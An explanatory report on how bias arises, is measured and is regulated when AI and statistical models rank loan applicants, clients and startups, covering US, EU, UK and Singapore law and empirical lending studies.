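# Bias and fairness when AI selects or ranks investments and clients: measurement and mitigation

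## What is ranked, who is affected and what counts as bias

Banks, lenders, financial advisers and investors use statistical models, and increasingly language models, to choose among people and companies. A model may predict whether a loan applicant will repay, or select which customers are worth a call from a human adviser or which young companies a fund should look at first. Researchers who study bias and fairness in this field ask whether such systems treat some groups worse than others, how to measure the difference, whether anything justifies it, and how to reduce it.

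These systems exist to differentiate. A lender, for example, has to tell likely repayers from likely defaulters, but traits that the law protects, such as sex or ethnic origin, often correlate with the risks it wants to measure. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026) describes this as a structural conflict between the economic need to sort people by risk and the ban on discrimination. The three work at the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, which issued the text in July 2026 as a discussion paper and not as its official position.

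### From a score to a decision

A lender builds a scoring model from past cases. It picks a target variable, which is the outcome the model will learn to predict, such as default, and a set of inputs, such as income, existing debts and time in the current job. Training finds the combination of inputs that best predicted the target variable in the past cases. For a new applicant, the model then returns a number, perhaps a 4% probability of default. This number affects the applicant only once the firm applies a rule to it.

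The simplest rule is a cut-off, and most loan decisions work this way. If a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 5%, an applicant at 4.9% gets the loan and one at 5.1% gets nothing, although their scores are nearly the same. A firm can also divide the scale into tiers with different services, so that clients in the top tier get a named adviser and the rest get an app. Or it can turn the score into a price, such as an interest rate, so that nobody is refused but some people pay more. In a ranked list, a score matters only in relation to other scores. If an investor reads only the top twenty of two thousand startups, a company can drop out of view because a rival's score went up.

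When testing such a system, the decision rule matters as much as the model. If one group's estimated risk is slightly higher than another's, a cut-off where many scores are close together can reject many more of that group's members, while a cut-off where there are few scores has little effect on them.

A person may review a model's score before the decision is made. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of what 13 banks told European Central Bank supervisors, AI models for credit mostly support human decisions, but banks often automate decisions on small retail loans. The banks also meant different things by human involvement, which in some cases was limited to explaining the decision to a customer who asked. Even when a person does review the score, the review may add little if they trust the score too readily, and reviewers have their own biases.

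### The main uses and who can lose by them

Loan approval and pricing is the use with the most evidence. A lender can harm creditworthy applicants by refusing them or charging a higher rate than their risk warrants. It can also harm borrowers by approving loans they cannot repay, which push them further into debt. A test that counts every approval as a benefit misses this second harm. Chhun and colleagues point out that European consumer-credit rules mainly guard against lending too much, whereas the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, focuses on wrongful exclusion.

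A bank has usually chosen whom to invite well before anyone applies. Decisions about marketing, pre-screening, credit limits and service levels are credit-adjacent, meaning that they do not grant credit but affect access to it or its terms. Many of them rely on client segmentation, the sorting of clients into groups that receive different offers, prices or service. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists client segmentation among banks' current uses of AI and describes it as grouping customers by similarity and profiling them by behaviour, preferences and transaction or credit history. It can harm people who never see a good offer or whom the bank steers towards a more expensive product, and they may never find out because they receive no refusal letter.

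Marketing also limits what a test of the later stages can show. Chhun and colleagues give the extreme example of an insurer that accepts only men as customers but could still present a perfectly equitable price list for men and women. Similarly, equal approval rates among a lender's applicants reveal little about the people its advertising never reached.

In automated financial advice, a client answers questions about income, goals and tolerance for losses, and software proposes a portfolio. An unsuitable portfolio harms the client, for example by being too cautious to fund their retirement or too risky for their means. Services that converse in ordinary language may also interpret some clients' answers less accurately than others', depending on the language or register they write in. Their recommendations may increasingly suit a typical client at the expense of people with different finances.

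Startup screening can harm both founders and the fund considering them. A venture capital fund may receive more proposals than its partners can read, so it uses software to score them on factors such as the founders' background, the market and early sales. A founder whose company ranks near the bottom loses the chance to have a partner consider it. The fund also loses if the software ranks good companies too low. The founder's complaint is about unequal treatment and the fund's is about returns, so they need different tests.

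Much the same split exists in the selection of loans and securities. On a lending platform, each entry is a borrower, who may not get the money if investors pass over the loan. When shares are ranked, each entry is a company, often with thousands of owners, and the party most at risk is the investor who mistakes a skewed selection for a neutral one.

### How common such systems are

The EBA found that 92% of EU banks deploy AI and the other 8% are testing or discussing it. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) takes its 86% figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. These totals are of limited help, because a bank that uses AI only to write up meetings may count as an adopter.

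The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms, made up of 203 financial technology companies (fintechs) and 149 traditional institutions. Of the firms that answered, 54% had AI at the pilot stage or beyond in credit risk and underwriting, 64% in marketing and personalisation, and 67% in sales and outreach. For investment research, the share was 69% among fintechs and 49% among traditional institutions. For professional financial advice, it was 34% among fintechs and 37% among traditional institutions. The figures are self-reported and include pilots, which may not yet affect any customers, so they are best read as an upper bound on live use among the firms surveyed.

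Large European banks look more hesitant about credit. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used AI for credit scoring, and those ten made up about 67% of the directly supervised banks that reported such a use in production. That implies a total of only about 15, while *AI’s impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of reporting banks at 110 for 2024. Differing definitions of AI partly explain the gap. Singh and colleagues note that it is still unsettled whether logistic regression, a long-established formula for estimating probabilities, counts as AI under the AI Act. A bank may therefore score every applicant by formula and report no AI, even though the same questions about fairness apply to those applicants.

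Language models are used less in lending than the volume of research on them might suggest. None of the banks in the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring in mid-2025. A year later, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, still described language models as non-standard for judging credit risk on their own, because they typically perform worse than established models on tabular data. Language models are more likely to be used to extract information from text for a conventional model, and they could pass on any bias they have to that model.

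### Disparity, bias and discrimination

Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of men and 60% of women. Chhun and colleagues call this gap a disparity, which they define as a systematic difference between groups in a model's outputs or performance. Disparities are common. A model that uses income, for example, will give different scores to groups with different incomes. A disparity alone does not show that the model made an error or that anyone was wronged.

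To find a bias, the tester must name a standard and show that the model systematically departs from it in a way that helps or harms a group. The usual standard is accuracy. If the model predicted that 6% of female borrowers would default and only 4% did, while its predictions for men were accurate, then it overstated women's risk, and some women were probably refused loans as a result. Quality of service is another possible standard. The choice of standard may decide whether a model counts as biased, as Chhun and colleagues imply when they contrast two ethical standards, the world as it is and the world as it should be. A model that correctly predicts more defaults in a group with a long history of low pay is unbiased by the first standard but biased by the second.

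Discrimination is bias that is unacceptable in its context, given the harm, the rights at stake and the law. A supervisor applies a legal standard, which differs between countries, and a firm may set a stricter one in its internal policy. In both cases, deciding whether a bias is discrimination requires judgement and cannot be done with statistics alone.

Keeping the findings separate helps avoid treating every disparity as discrimination, or seeing discrimination only where somebody intended it. But the scheme is slightly too simple, because it makes every case of discrimination a bias and every bias a disparity. A manager who turns away one applicant because of her religion has discriminated even if the bank's totals show no gap.

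The same terms apply to systems that rank companies. If a language model ranks large companies above smaller ones with equal prospects, the ranking is biased when judged by prospects, and an investor who relies on it may earn lower returns. This bias is not by itself discrimination against a person, because company size is not a personal attribute that the law protects. Discrimination could become an issue if the ranking disadvantaged a group of people, for example if women had founded a much larger share of the smaller companies than of the large ones and expected returns did not justify the ranking.

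### Protected characteristics and proxies

A protected characteristic is a personal attribute that the law forbids or limits as a basis for different treatment. Protected characteristics vary between laws. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union names sex, race, ethnic or social origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, among others, and the French Penal Code lists 26.

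A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic. The standard example is postcode, which is not legally protected but can correlate strongly with ethnic origin, income or even political opinion. Many useful inputs are proxies to some degree, so being a proxy does not by itself make an input unacceptable. Chhun and colleagues cite two examples from European Commission guidelines on car insurance. Men tend to be taller than women and to drive cars with more powerful engines. An insurer may still price by engine size, because it bears directly on risk, but not by the driver's height, which has no objective link to risk and would serve only as a stand-in for sex.

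For a long time the usual safeguard was to leave protected characteristics out of the model, which is called fairness through unawareness. Approval rates can still differ widely between groups under this method, as an invented example shows. A lender has 100 applicants in each of two districts. The north has 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and the south has 20 from group A and 80 from group B. In both districts 5% of group A and 10% of group B default. The lender deletes group membership from its data but keeps the postcode. Its model then predicts 6 defaults per 100 applicants in the north (4 from group A and 2 from group B) and 9 per 100 in the south. With a cut-off at 7%, the lender approves everyone in the north and rejects everyone in the south, so it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

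In this example, living in the south does not affect anyone's ability to repay. The postcode predicts default only because it predicts the group. Deleting group membership did soften the outcome, since a lender using it openly would have approved all of group A and none of group B. But every further input that correlates with the group, such as type of telephone or spending habits, lets the model infer people's group more accurately and pushes the approval rates back towards 100% and zero. Chhun and colleagues therefore consider the method largely obsolete for AI models, which use many inputs at once. They report that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial supervisor, has also concluded that it no longer suits such models.

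Text can reveal a protected trait such as race more directly. Tripathy and Buckmann built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched on credit score, income and other relevant details and differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. Any system that reads the name has a clue to the applicant's race, even if the application has no field for it.

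Deleting data on group membership also makes bias harder to test for, because a lender without it cannot directly compare approval rates between groups. Some researchers therefore want firms to collect such data and use it to detect discrimination, though data-protection law often restricts this.

### Group and individual fairness

The lender with two districts also violates individual fairness, the principle that similar cases should receive similar treatment. It lends to an applicant from group B in the north with a 10% risk, but not to an applicant from group A in the south with a 5% risk. Group fairness criteria compare whole groups and can require, for example, that men and women obtain loans at the same rate or face the same error rate. The gap between 80% and 20% violates the requirement of equal loan rates.

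Individual fairness is close to the legal idea that each person should be judged on their own situation, and in theory it sacrifices less accuracy. In practice it rests on two assumptions that are hard to check. The first is that someone can define when two applicants are similar, such as whether a nurse with a permanent post resembles a freelance designer who earned the same last year. The second is that the records describe people fairly. If past discrimination lowered one applicant's recorded income, treating her like others with that income continues the disadvantage.

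Chhun and colleagues concentrate on group comparisons because these need only outcomes and group labels. Forcing approval or error rates to match across groups will generally make a model misclassify more people, and a good result for a group does not guarantee that any one member is treated fairly. The result also depends on how the tester draws the groups. A model can treat men and women alike overall while putting women under 25 at a marked disadvantage, which a comparison by sex alone would miss. Crossing sex with age, and then with ethnic origin, reveals such cases, but each added division leaves fewer people in each group and makes the estimates less stable.

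## Which differences in treatment the law forbids

Anti-discrimination law offers two ways to challenge a lending decision. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more and lacks sufficient justification. European and British law call their close equivalents direct and indirect discrimination. A tester has to know which applies, because a gap in approval rates is the starting point for a disparate impact claim but proves little by itself about disparate treatment.

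### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A lender that deducts points because an applicant is a woman treats her differently because of her sex, even if sex predicts default in its data. A lender also treats applicants differently because of their group if it asks only those of one ethnic origin for extra documents, or picks a neutral-looking input to keep a group out. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US statute on credit discrimination, has a narrow exception for age. A statistically sound scoring system may consider age if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them.

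Disparate impact does not depend on motive. The US Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employment case. Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA, included it as the "effects test" from 1977 until 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes those rules, removed it. The CFPB's notice of the change, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), restates the old standard. A neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means.

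Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than $40,000, and this excludes 20% of men and 35% of women. Once a challenger shows this disparity, the lender must offer a business justification, perhaps that people who earn less than $40,000 default more often. If the justification holds, the next question is whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. A cap on debt payments as a share of income might predict default equally well while excluding 22% of men and 26% of women. The income floor would then fail the test, even though the lender had a sound reason for it. The test is modeled on US employment law, where the challenger must prove the disparity and the alternative, and the employer must prove the justification.

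The legal position of the lender that approved everyone in the northern district and nobody in the southern one depends heavily on which test applies. If the lender kept postcode as an input only because it predicted default, a disparate treatment claim would probably fail. Under the effects test, the lender would have to defend using postcode, and a challenger could ask why it did not use inputs more directly related to repayment.

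### The rule of April 2026

The CFPB published its rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The rule followed an April 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion breaches the Act only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. This is hard to prove for a machine-learned model, because training selects inputs for their predictive power and there may be nobody who intended to favour or harm any group.

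The Bureau argues mainly from the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because the Act forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, a phrase that refers to consequences. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, which the Bureau reads as a reference to motive. The 1977 test was based on congressional committee reports, which the Bureau gives little weight against the text.

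It also argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which may raise constitutional problems, and that the effects test burdens developers of AI models that could widen access to credit.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, answers in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the phrase "on the basis of" appears in *Griggs* itself, and that Congress had that case in mind when it wrote the credit law. A 1976 Senate report told courts and agencies that they could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. Other opponents told the Bureau that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision, and pointed out that the Bureau had given no example of a lender balancing outcomes by race.

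Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, is a problem for the CFPB's position that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. The section bars discrimination "because of" race and contains no phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court read it as covering disparate impact. The CFPB replies that an exemption for appraisers in the same section would be pointless if only intent counted, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. That difference is real, but the two lending provisions are otherwise so similar that the outcome in court is hard to predict.

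Courts decide what ECOA means, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended their practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts had assumed that ECOA covers disparate impact, and two had found that it does, though with little analysis. The Supreme Court vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. No appeals court has definitively ruled out such claims, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, so private plaintiffs can still bring them.

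The Bureau says the change may leave some consumers with less legal protection or make it harder for them to get credit, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The Bureau expects the change to lower lenders' compliance costs, but it lacks the data to say by how much.

### Special purpose credit programs

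ECOA lets lenders set up special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to people whom ordinary lending serves badly. Such a program could limit eligibility to women who own small businesses, a restriction that would otherwise be disparate treatment.

For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for credit programs aimed at disadvantaged borrowers. They can still use characteristics such as age or religion, but for each participant they need evidence that, without the program, the characteristic would keep that person from getting the credit. Consumer advocates objected that no lender would sign what amounts to a declaration that it would otherwise break the law. In response, the CFPB cites the history of the 1976 statute, whose drafters described the exemption as meant for people who would otherwise "effectively be denied credit".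 In June 2026 the Bureau also withdrew its guidance on setting up such programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). The new eligibility limits largely do not apply to nonprofit and government-backed programs.

### The lawsuits

In May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the federal court for the District of Columbia to have the rule annulled. It argues that the rule violates ECOA and that the procedure for adopting it was defective, with a comment period of only 32 days. NCLC notes that the suit did not ask the court to halt the rule temporarily.

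The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on 29 October in the federal court for Massachusetts. It challenges the rule's end to the effects test, its limits on special purpose programs and its narrower ban on discouraging applicants (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC represents these plaintiffs, so its commentary on the rule comes from a participant in the dispute. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling in either case, and the rule remained in force.

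### What remains in the United States

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, including loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and loans secured on one. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court's ruling that the Act allows these claims does not depend on that regulation. The Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and family status. Only ECOA covers age, marital status and income from public assistance, so a mortgage model that unintentionally disadvantages older applicants is no longer subject to an effects test under the federal rules.

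For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the effects test remains mainly in state law. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law.

New Jersey adopted a detailed rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the lenders' account, in which a challenger may rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. In home lending, they say, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association argues that the rule pushes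 lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero wrote. If the lenders' description is right, a firm in New Jersey needs to document a search for alternatives before anyone complains, whereas elsewhere it may be able to wait for a challenger to propose an alternative.

### The European Union

EU directives forbid direct and indirect discrimination by race, ethnic origin or sex in services available to the public. A neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Judging whether the means are necessary involves considering alternatives, much as in the last step of the American test. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, bars discrimination against consumers on any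 ground in the EU Charter, though lenders may offer different terms for objective reasons.

The AI Act adds duties about how firms build and run AI systems. AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons or sets their credit score is high-risk under the Act, unless it is used to detect fraud. The provider, which may be the bank itself, must examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. It must also document the system and allow for human oversight. A bank that uses such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The Act sets no maximum disparity, so a firm could complete the required documentation and assessments and still lose a discrimination case.

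These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses. The directives on discrimination apply in the meantime. They also apply to a lender whose simple scoring formula may not count as AI.

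### The United Kingdom and Singapore

Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids direct and indirect discrimination in services, but a firm can justify a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Financial firms have an exception for age, but any risk assessment that uses age must rest on relevant information from a reasonable source. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty goes further by requiring firms to monitor routinely, even without a complaint, whether distinct groups of retail customers get worse outcomes.

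Singapore relies on its financial supervisor, which in its 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency asks firms to justify any AI decision that systematically disadvantages individuals or groups, and any use of personal attributes as inputs. The principles are not binding law, and a refused customer cannot sue under them.

### Collecting and using group data

The law often limits collection of the demographic data needed to test for bias. Regulation B generally forbids US lenders to ask about applicants' race, sex or religion. The main exception is home loans, for which lenders must record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex for monitoring. Lenders may also collect such data for a formal self-test.

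A separate rule will require lenders to report some data on small-business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a May 2026 revision removed pricing and reasons for denial from the required data, and exempted merchant cash advances and small loans. Lenders must comply by 1 January 2028. Without the removed data, outsiders will see who was refused but will struggle to tell why.

Lenders without such data often estimate group membership from names and addresses. Several asked the CFPB to confirm that they may continue. It declined to add any clarification, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, but it did not prohibit the practice. Husch Blackwell nonetheless reads the rule as a signal that lenders can keep doing this.

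EU data-protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among others. Age and sex are not on that list, so a bank can usually test for gaps between age groups or between men and women without special permission. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process the specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias and record why it needed them. In 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission to firms that only use a system and to systems outside the high-risk list.

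The Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, in creditworthiness assessments, so data used to test for bias must stay separate from the model's inputs. British law separately permits the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment.

### Marketing, client tiers and equity investment

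The law protects people less in marketing than in lending itself. ECOA covers every aspect of a credit transaction, including business credit and the servicing of existing loans, so it applies when a lender cuts someone's credit limit. Marketing mostly falls under Regulation B's ban on discouraging applicants. That ban used to cover acts and practices, such as where a lender advertised. It now covers only words and images that the lender knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person believe that they would be refused or offered worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging the others. NCLC predicts more digital redlining, in which a lender shows its best offers online only to preselected audiences. The ban may not cover a model that leaves a group off a mailing list, because the model's choice involves no words or images.

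An adviser's service tiers involve no credit, so ECOA does not apply to them. A federal civil-rights statute still forbids intentional race discrimination in contracts, and some state laws on businesses open to the public may apply. In the EU, neither marketing nor client segmentation is on the AI Act's high-risk list unless the system also evaluates creditworthiness. The EU's directives on race and sex discrimination cover access to services, although the one on sex exempts the content of advertising. British law is broader, because the Equality Act covers the terms and quality of a service and the Consumer Duty covers communications and support.

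Founders seeking equity investment have the least protection. ECOA covers their applications for bank loans but not their requests for investment, because buying shares is not extending credit. The federal statute on contracts covers only intentional race discrimination. In 2024 an appeals court relied on it to halt a grant contest that the venture firm Fearless Fund had reserved for Black women. A 2023 California law requires many venture capital firms to report the demographics of the founders they back, but sets no standard for whom they fund. New Jersey's rule also covers contracting and might apply to investment agreements. EU and British equality laws centre on services offered to the public, and a private investment decision may well fall outside that category. When a system ranks listed shares or companies themselves, the relevant duties are usually those an adviser owes the investor.

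| Decision | Jurisdiction | Applicable test |
|---|---|---|
| Home loans | US | Disparate treatment; disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Other consumer and business credit | US | Disparate treatment under Regulation B; disparate impact under some state laws, with ECOA claims contested |
| Marketing of credit | US | Discouraging statements under Regulation B; housing and state law may add disparate impact |
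| Adviser's client tiers | US | Intentional race discrimination; state law varies |
| Consumer credit scoring | EU | Direct and indirect discrimination; AI Act duties from the agreed date of 2 December 2027 |
| Marketing and client tiers | EU | Direct and indirect discrimination by race or sex, with gaps for advertising; national law may add grounds |
| Retail credit, marketing and client tiers | UK | Direct and indirect discrimination; monitoring of outcomes under the Consumer Duty |
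| AI decisions by financial firms | Singapore | Justification under non-binding principles |
| Equity investment in startups | US | Intentional race discrimination; no equivalent of ECOA |
| Equity investment in startups | EU and UK | No specific duty; reach of general equality law uncertain |

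## How unequal treatment enters a scoring model

A lender can set out to predict risk fairly and still end up with a model that treats groups unequally, because every step from design to daily use can put some applicants at a disadvantage. Chhun and colleagues trace the causes to the training data, to modelling choices and to the effect of a model's decisions on later data. In roughly the order in which a lender would meet them, the main entry points are:

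| Step | What can go wrong | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target variable | The target leaves out part of what the lender cares about | Real lending data, on human examiners |
| Collecting past cases | Earlier refusals shape the records | Mostly argument |
| Reading credit files | Thin or noisy files make predictions less accurate | Real lending data; effect on approvals estimated with a model |
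| Training the model | A flexible model combines inputs into a proxy | Real lending data; effect on approvals and interest rates simulated |
| Training the model | A missing factor makes the model misjudge a group | Pattern seen in real lending data; possible cause simulated |
| Setting the cut-off | Small score gaps become many refusals | Arithmetic |
| Using the model repeatedly | Refused people build no record | Argument |

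### Choosing what to predict

The lender first has to decide what the model should predict. The lender may care most about profit over the whole life of a loan, but that takes years to observe, so it uses an earlier measure, such as missed payments in the first few months. This substitute leads to unequal treatment if it undervalues one group's loans more than another's. A wealth manager that ranks clients by next year's revenue runs a similar risk.

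In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019) studied loan decisions made by human examiners at a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom. Applications reached examiners more or less at random, so the researchers could study marginal applicants, who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one. If examiners hold everyone to the same standard, marginal loans should be about equally profitable in every group. The examiners were biased against immigrants and older people when judged by long-run profit, but showed no significant bias on the short-run measure that the firm used to evaluate them.

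A model trained on the short-run measure would probably have the same fault. An auditor who checked its predictions against that measure would find little wrong, and would see the gap only by comparing them with long-run profit. The remedy is to change the target, because more data or a better algorithm would only help the lender predict the wrong outcome more accurately.

### Records of past exclusion

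Next, the lender collects past cases. If it trains the model to reproduce earlier approvals, the model will copy any prejudice in them. Training on repayment avoids this, but the lender observes outcomes only for the people it accepted, a problem known as selective labels.

Past exclusion can also affect the inputs. If every bank refused someone a mortgage in 2010, she has no record of mortgage payments today, and a model may treat that gap as a lack of evidence that she repays. An input that depends on other lenders' earlier decisions and is scarcer in one group is a warning sign for an auditor, especially if refused members of that group borrowed elsewhere and repaid well. Training the model to predict repayment instead of approval removes the prejudice copied from past approvals. To correct the inputs, the lender also needs information that people can generate without having borrowed before,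 such as rent payments.

### Thin and noisy credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, asked why US credit scores predict default less accurately for some groups than others. They distinguish two explanations. The first is modelling bias, a fault in how the model turns data into predictions, which a better model could correct. For example, one formula for everyone may fit a minority badly, or training may give a small group little weight because it contributes little to the average error. The second is data bias, where credit files contain less information about some people, which a better model could not correct.

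The researchers used credit files on 50 million anonymised consumers for 2009 to 2017, linked to marketing and property records. They estimated minority status from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income. To include people whose mortgage applications had failed, they checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years.

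The study's main measure of accuracy was the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not default. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

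To test for modelling bias, researchers built their own models on data from about 365,000 US mortgage applicants, using logistic regression and two machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees. Neither training a separate model for each group nor reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally changed the accuracy gap between groups much. Chhun and colleagues warn that models trained to minimise average error will favour majority groups, but this effect contributed almost nothing to the accuracy gap in these data.

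Differences in credit files explained much more of the accuracy gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely as other consumers to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people with a serious past default, which was about twice as common among minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by their default history and the length and variety of their files. Differences in how common these types were in each group accounted for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap.

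Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted, which suggests that a first default is harder to predict in some groups. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, did not reduce the gap. Less stable incomes may be a cause, but the evidence is only suggestive. If so, part of the gap would remain even with complete credit files.

Noise can lead to refusals even if it contains no systematic error against a group. A lender with an uncertain signal will rationally move its estimate towards the average for similar applicants. Suppose that average is an 8% risk of default, one applicant's file suggests 3%, and the cut-off is 5%. If the file is detailed, the lender might give it 80% of the weight and estimate her risk at 4% (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 8%), so she gets the loan. If the file is thin and warrants only half the weight, the estimate is 5.5% and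 the lender refuses her. In a group whose average risk is below the cut-off, the same uncertainty would instead lead the lender to approve some poor risks.

Blattner and Nelson estimated the size of this effect with a model of a mortgage lender, fitted to observed approvals, scores and defaults. To estimate how often marginal borrowers default, they used the fact that banks lend somewhat more just before regulators examine their record in poorer areas. Marginal minority borrowers defaulted at a rate of 6.9% and marginal non-minority borrowers at 6.3%. These similar rates give no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

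In the fitted model, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. In simulations, making the scores equally precise raised minority approvals by 8 percentage points, from a base of about 35%, and closed about half the gap with non-minority applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer refusals of people who deserved a loan. The approval gap for low-income applicants shrank by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also exposed bad risks. The simulations assume, among other things, perfectly competitive lenders and normally distributed noise.

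An auditor would recognise this mechanism by a lower AUC within the affected group, especially among people with thin credit files. The lender needs more information about each person, because a larger sample of equally thin files or a different model would help little. In the simulation, removing every input except the credit score widened the gap in wrongful refusals, so the other information lenders already use seems to help disadvantaged applicants.

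### Flexible models and the inference of group membership

Blattner and Nelson compared how well models work for each group. *Predictably Unequal?*, by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), instead examines who gains and who loses when lenders replace a traditional model with machine learning. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022.

A more flexible model leaves the average predicted risk unchanged but spreads individual predictions further apart, so some borrowers look safer than before and others riskier. Fuster and colleagues identify two ways this can affect groups differently.

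The first is flexibility in fitting real patterns. Suppose people with very low and very high incomes both default more often than a straight-line formula predicts. A flexible model fits this curve and raises the predicted risk at both ends. A group whose incomes are more spread out then gets a higher predicted risk on average, even though group membership has no effect on default.

The second is triangulation, in which the model infers group membership from permitted inputs. Suppose that risk does follow a straight line, but one group defaults more at every income and has more members at both ends of the scale. An extreme income is then a clue to group membership, so a flexible model singles out both ends for higher predicted risk, which a straight line cannot do. The predictions change in the same way in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

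Researchers linked 9.4 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013 to data on borrowers' race and ethnicity. They predicted whether a borrower would fall 90 days behind within three years, first with logistic regression and then with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They trained both models on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The random forest raised R², the share of variation in default that a model explains, by 14.3% from a base of only about 0.03. Switching to the random forest was more likely to raise the predicted risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others.

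The researchers then added race to the traditional model. If the random forest had gained its accuracy mainly by inferring race, this step should have produced most of the same gain. It produced 6% of the improvement in AUC and 3% of the improvement in R², while the switch to machine learning accounted for about 92% of each. Inferring race mattered more for the precision score, which reflects how many predicted defaults are real ones. Race and its interactions with other inputs accounted for about 31% of that gain.

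Flexibility was therefore the main source of the gain in accuracy in this mortgage data, but the random forest could also predict which borrowers were Black or Hispanic somewhat better than the traditional models. The test splits only the gain in accuracy between flexibility and triangulation, so it doesn't show how much of the harm to Black and Hispanic borrowers came from triangulation.

Fuster and colleagues simulated the effects of machine learning in a competitive market where lenders charge each borrower a break-even interest rate and refuse those for whom no such rate exists. Machine learning raised acceptance from 77.7% to 79.3% for Black borrowers and from 90.3% to 91.1% for non-Hispanic White borrowers, so the gap narrowed slightly. But the gap between the two groups' average interest rates widened from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points, which an audit of approvals alone would have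 missed.

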